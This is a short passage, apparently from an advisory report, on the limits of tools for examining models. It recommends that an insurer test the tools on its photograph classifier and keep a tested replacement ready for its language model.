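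An engineer using any of these tools has to choose the settings, supply clean data and judge the result, so two engineers could reach different conclusions about the same model. The insurer can reasonably experiment with the tools on its photograph classifier, where it has clean pictures and can start again if necessary. For the language model, it should plan to switch to another version or supplier, and keep that replacement tested and ready.
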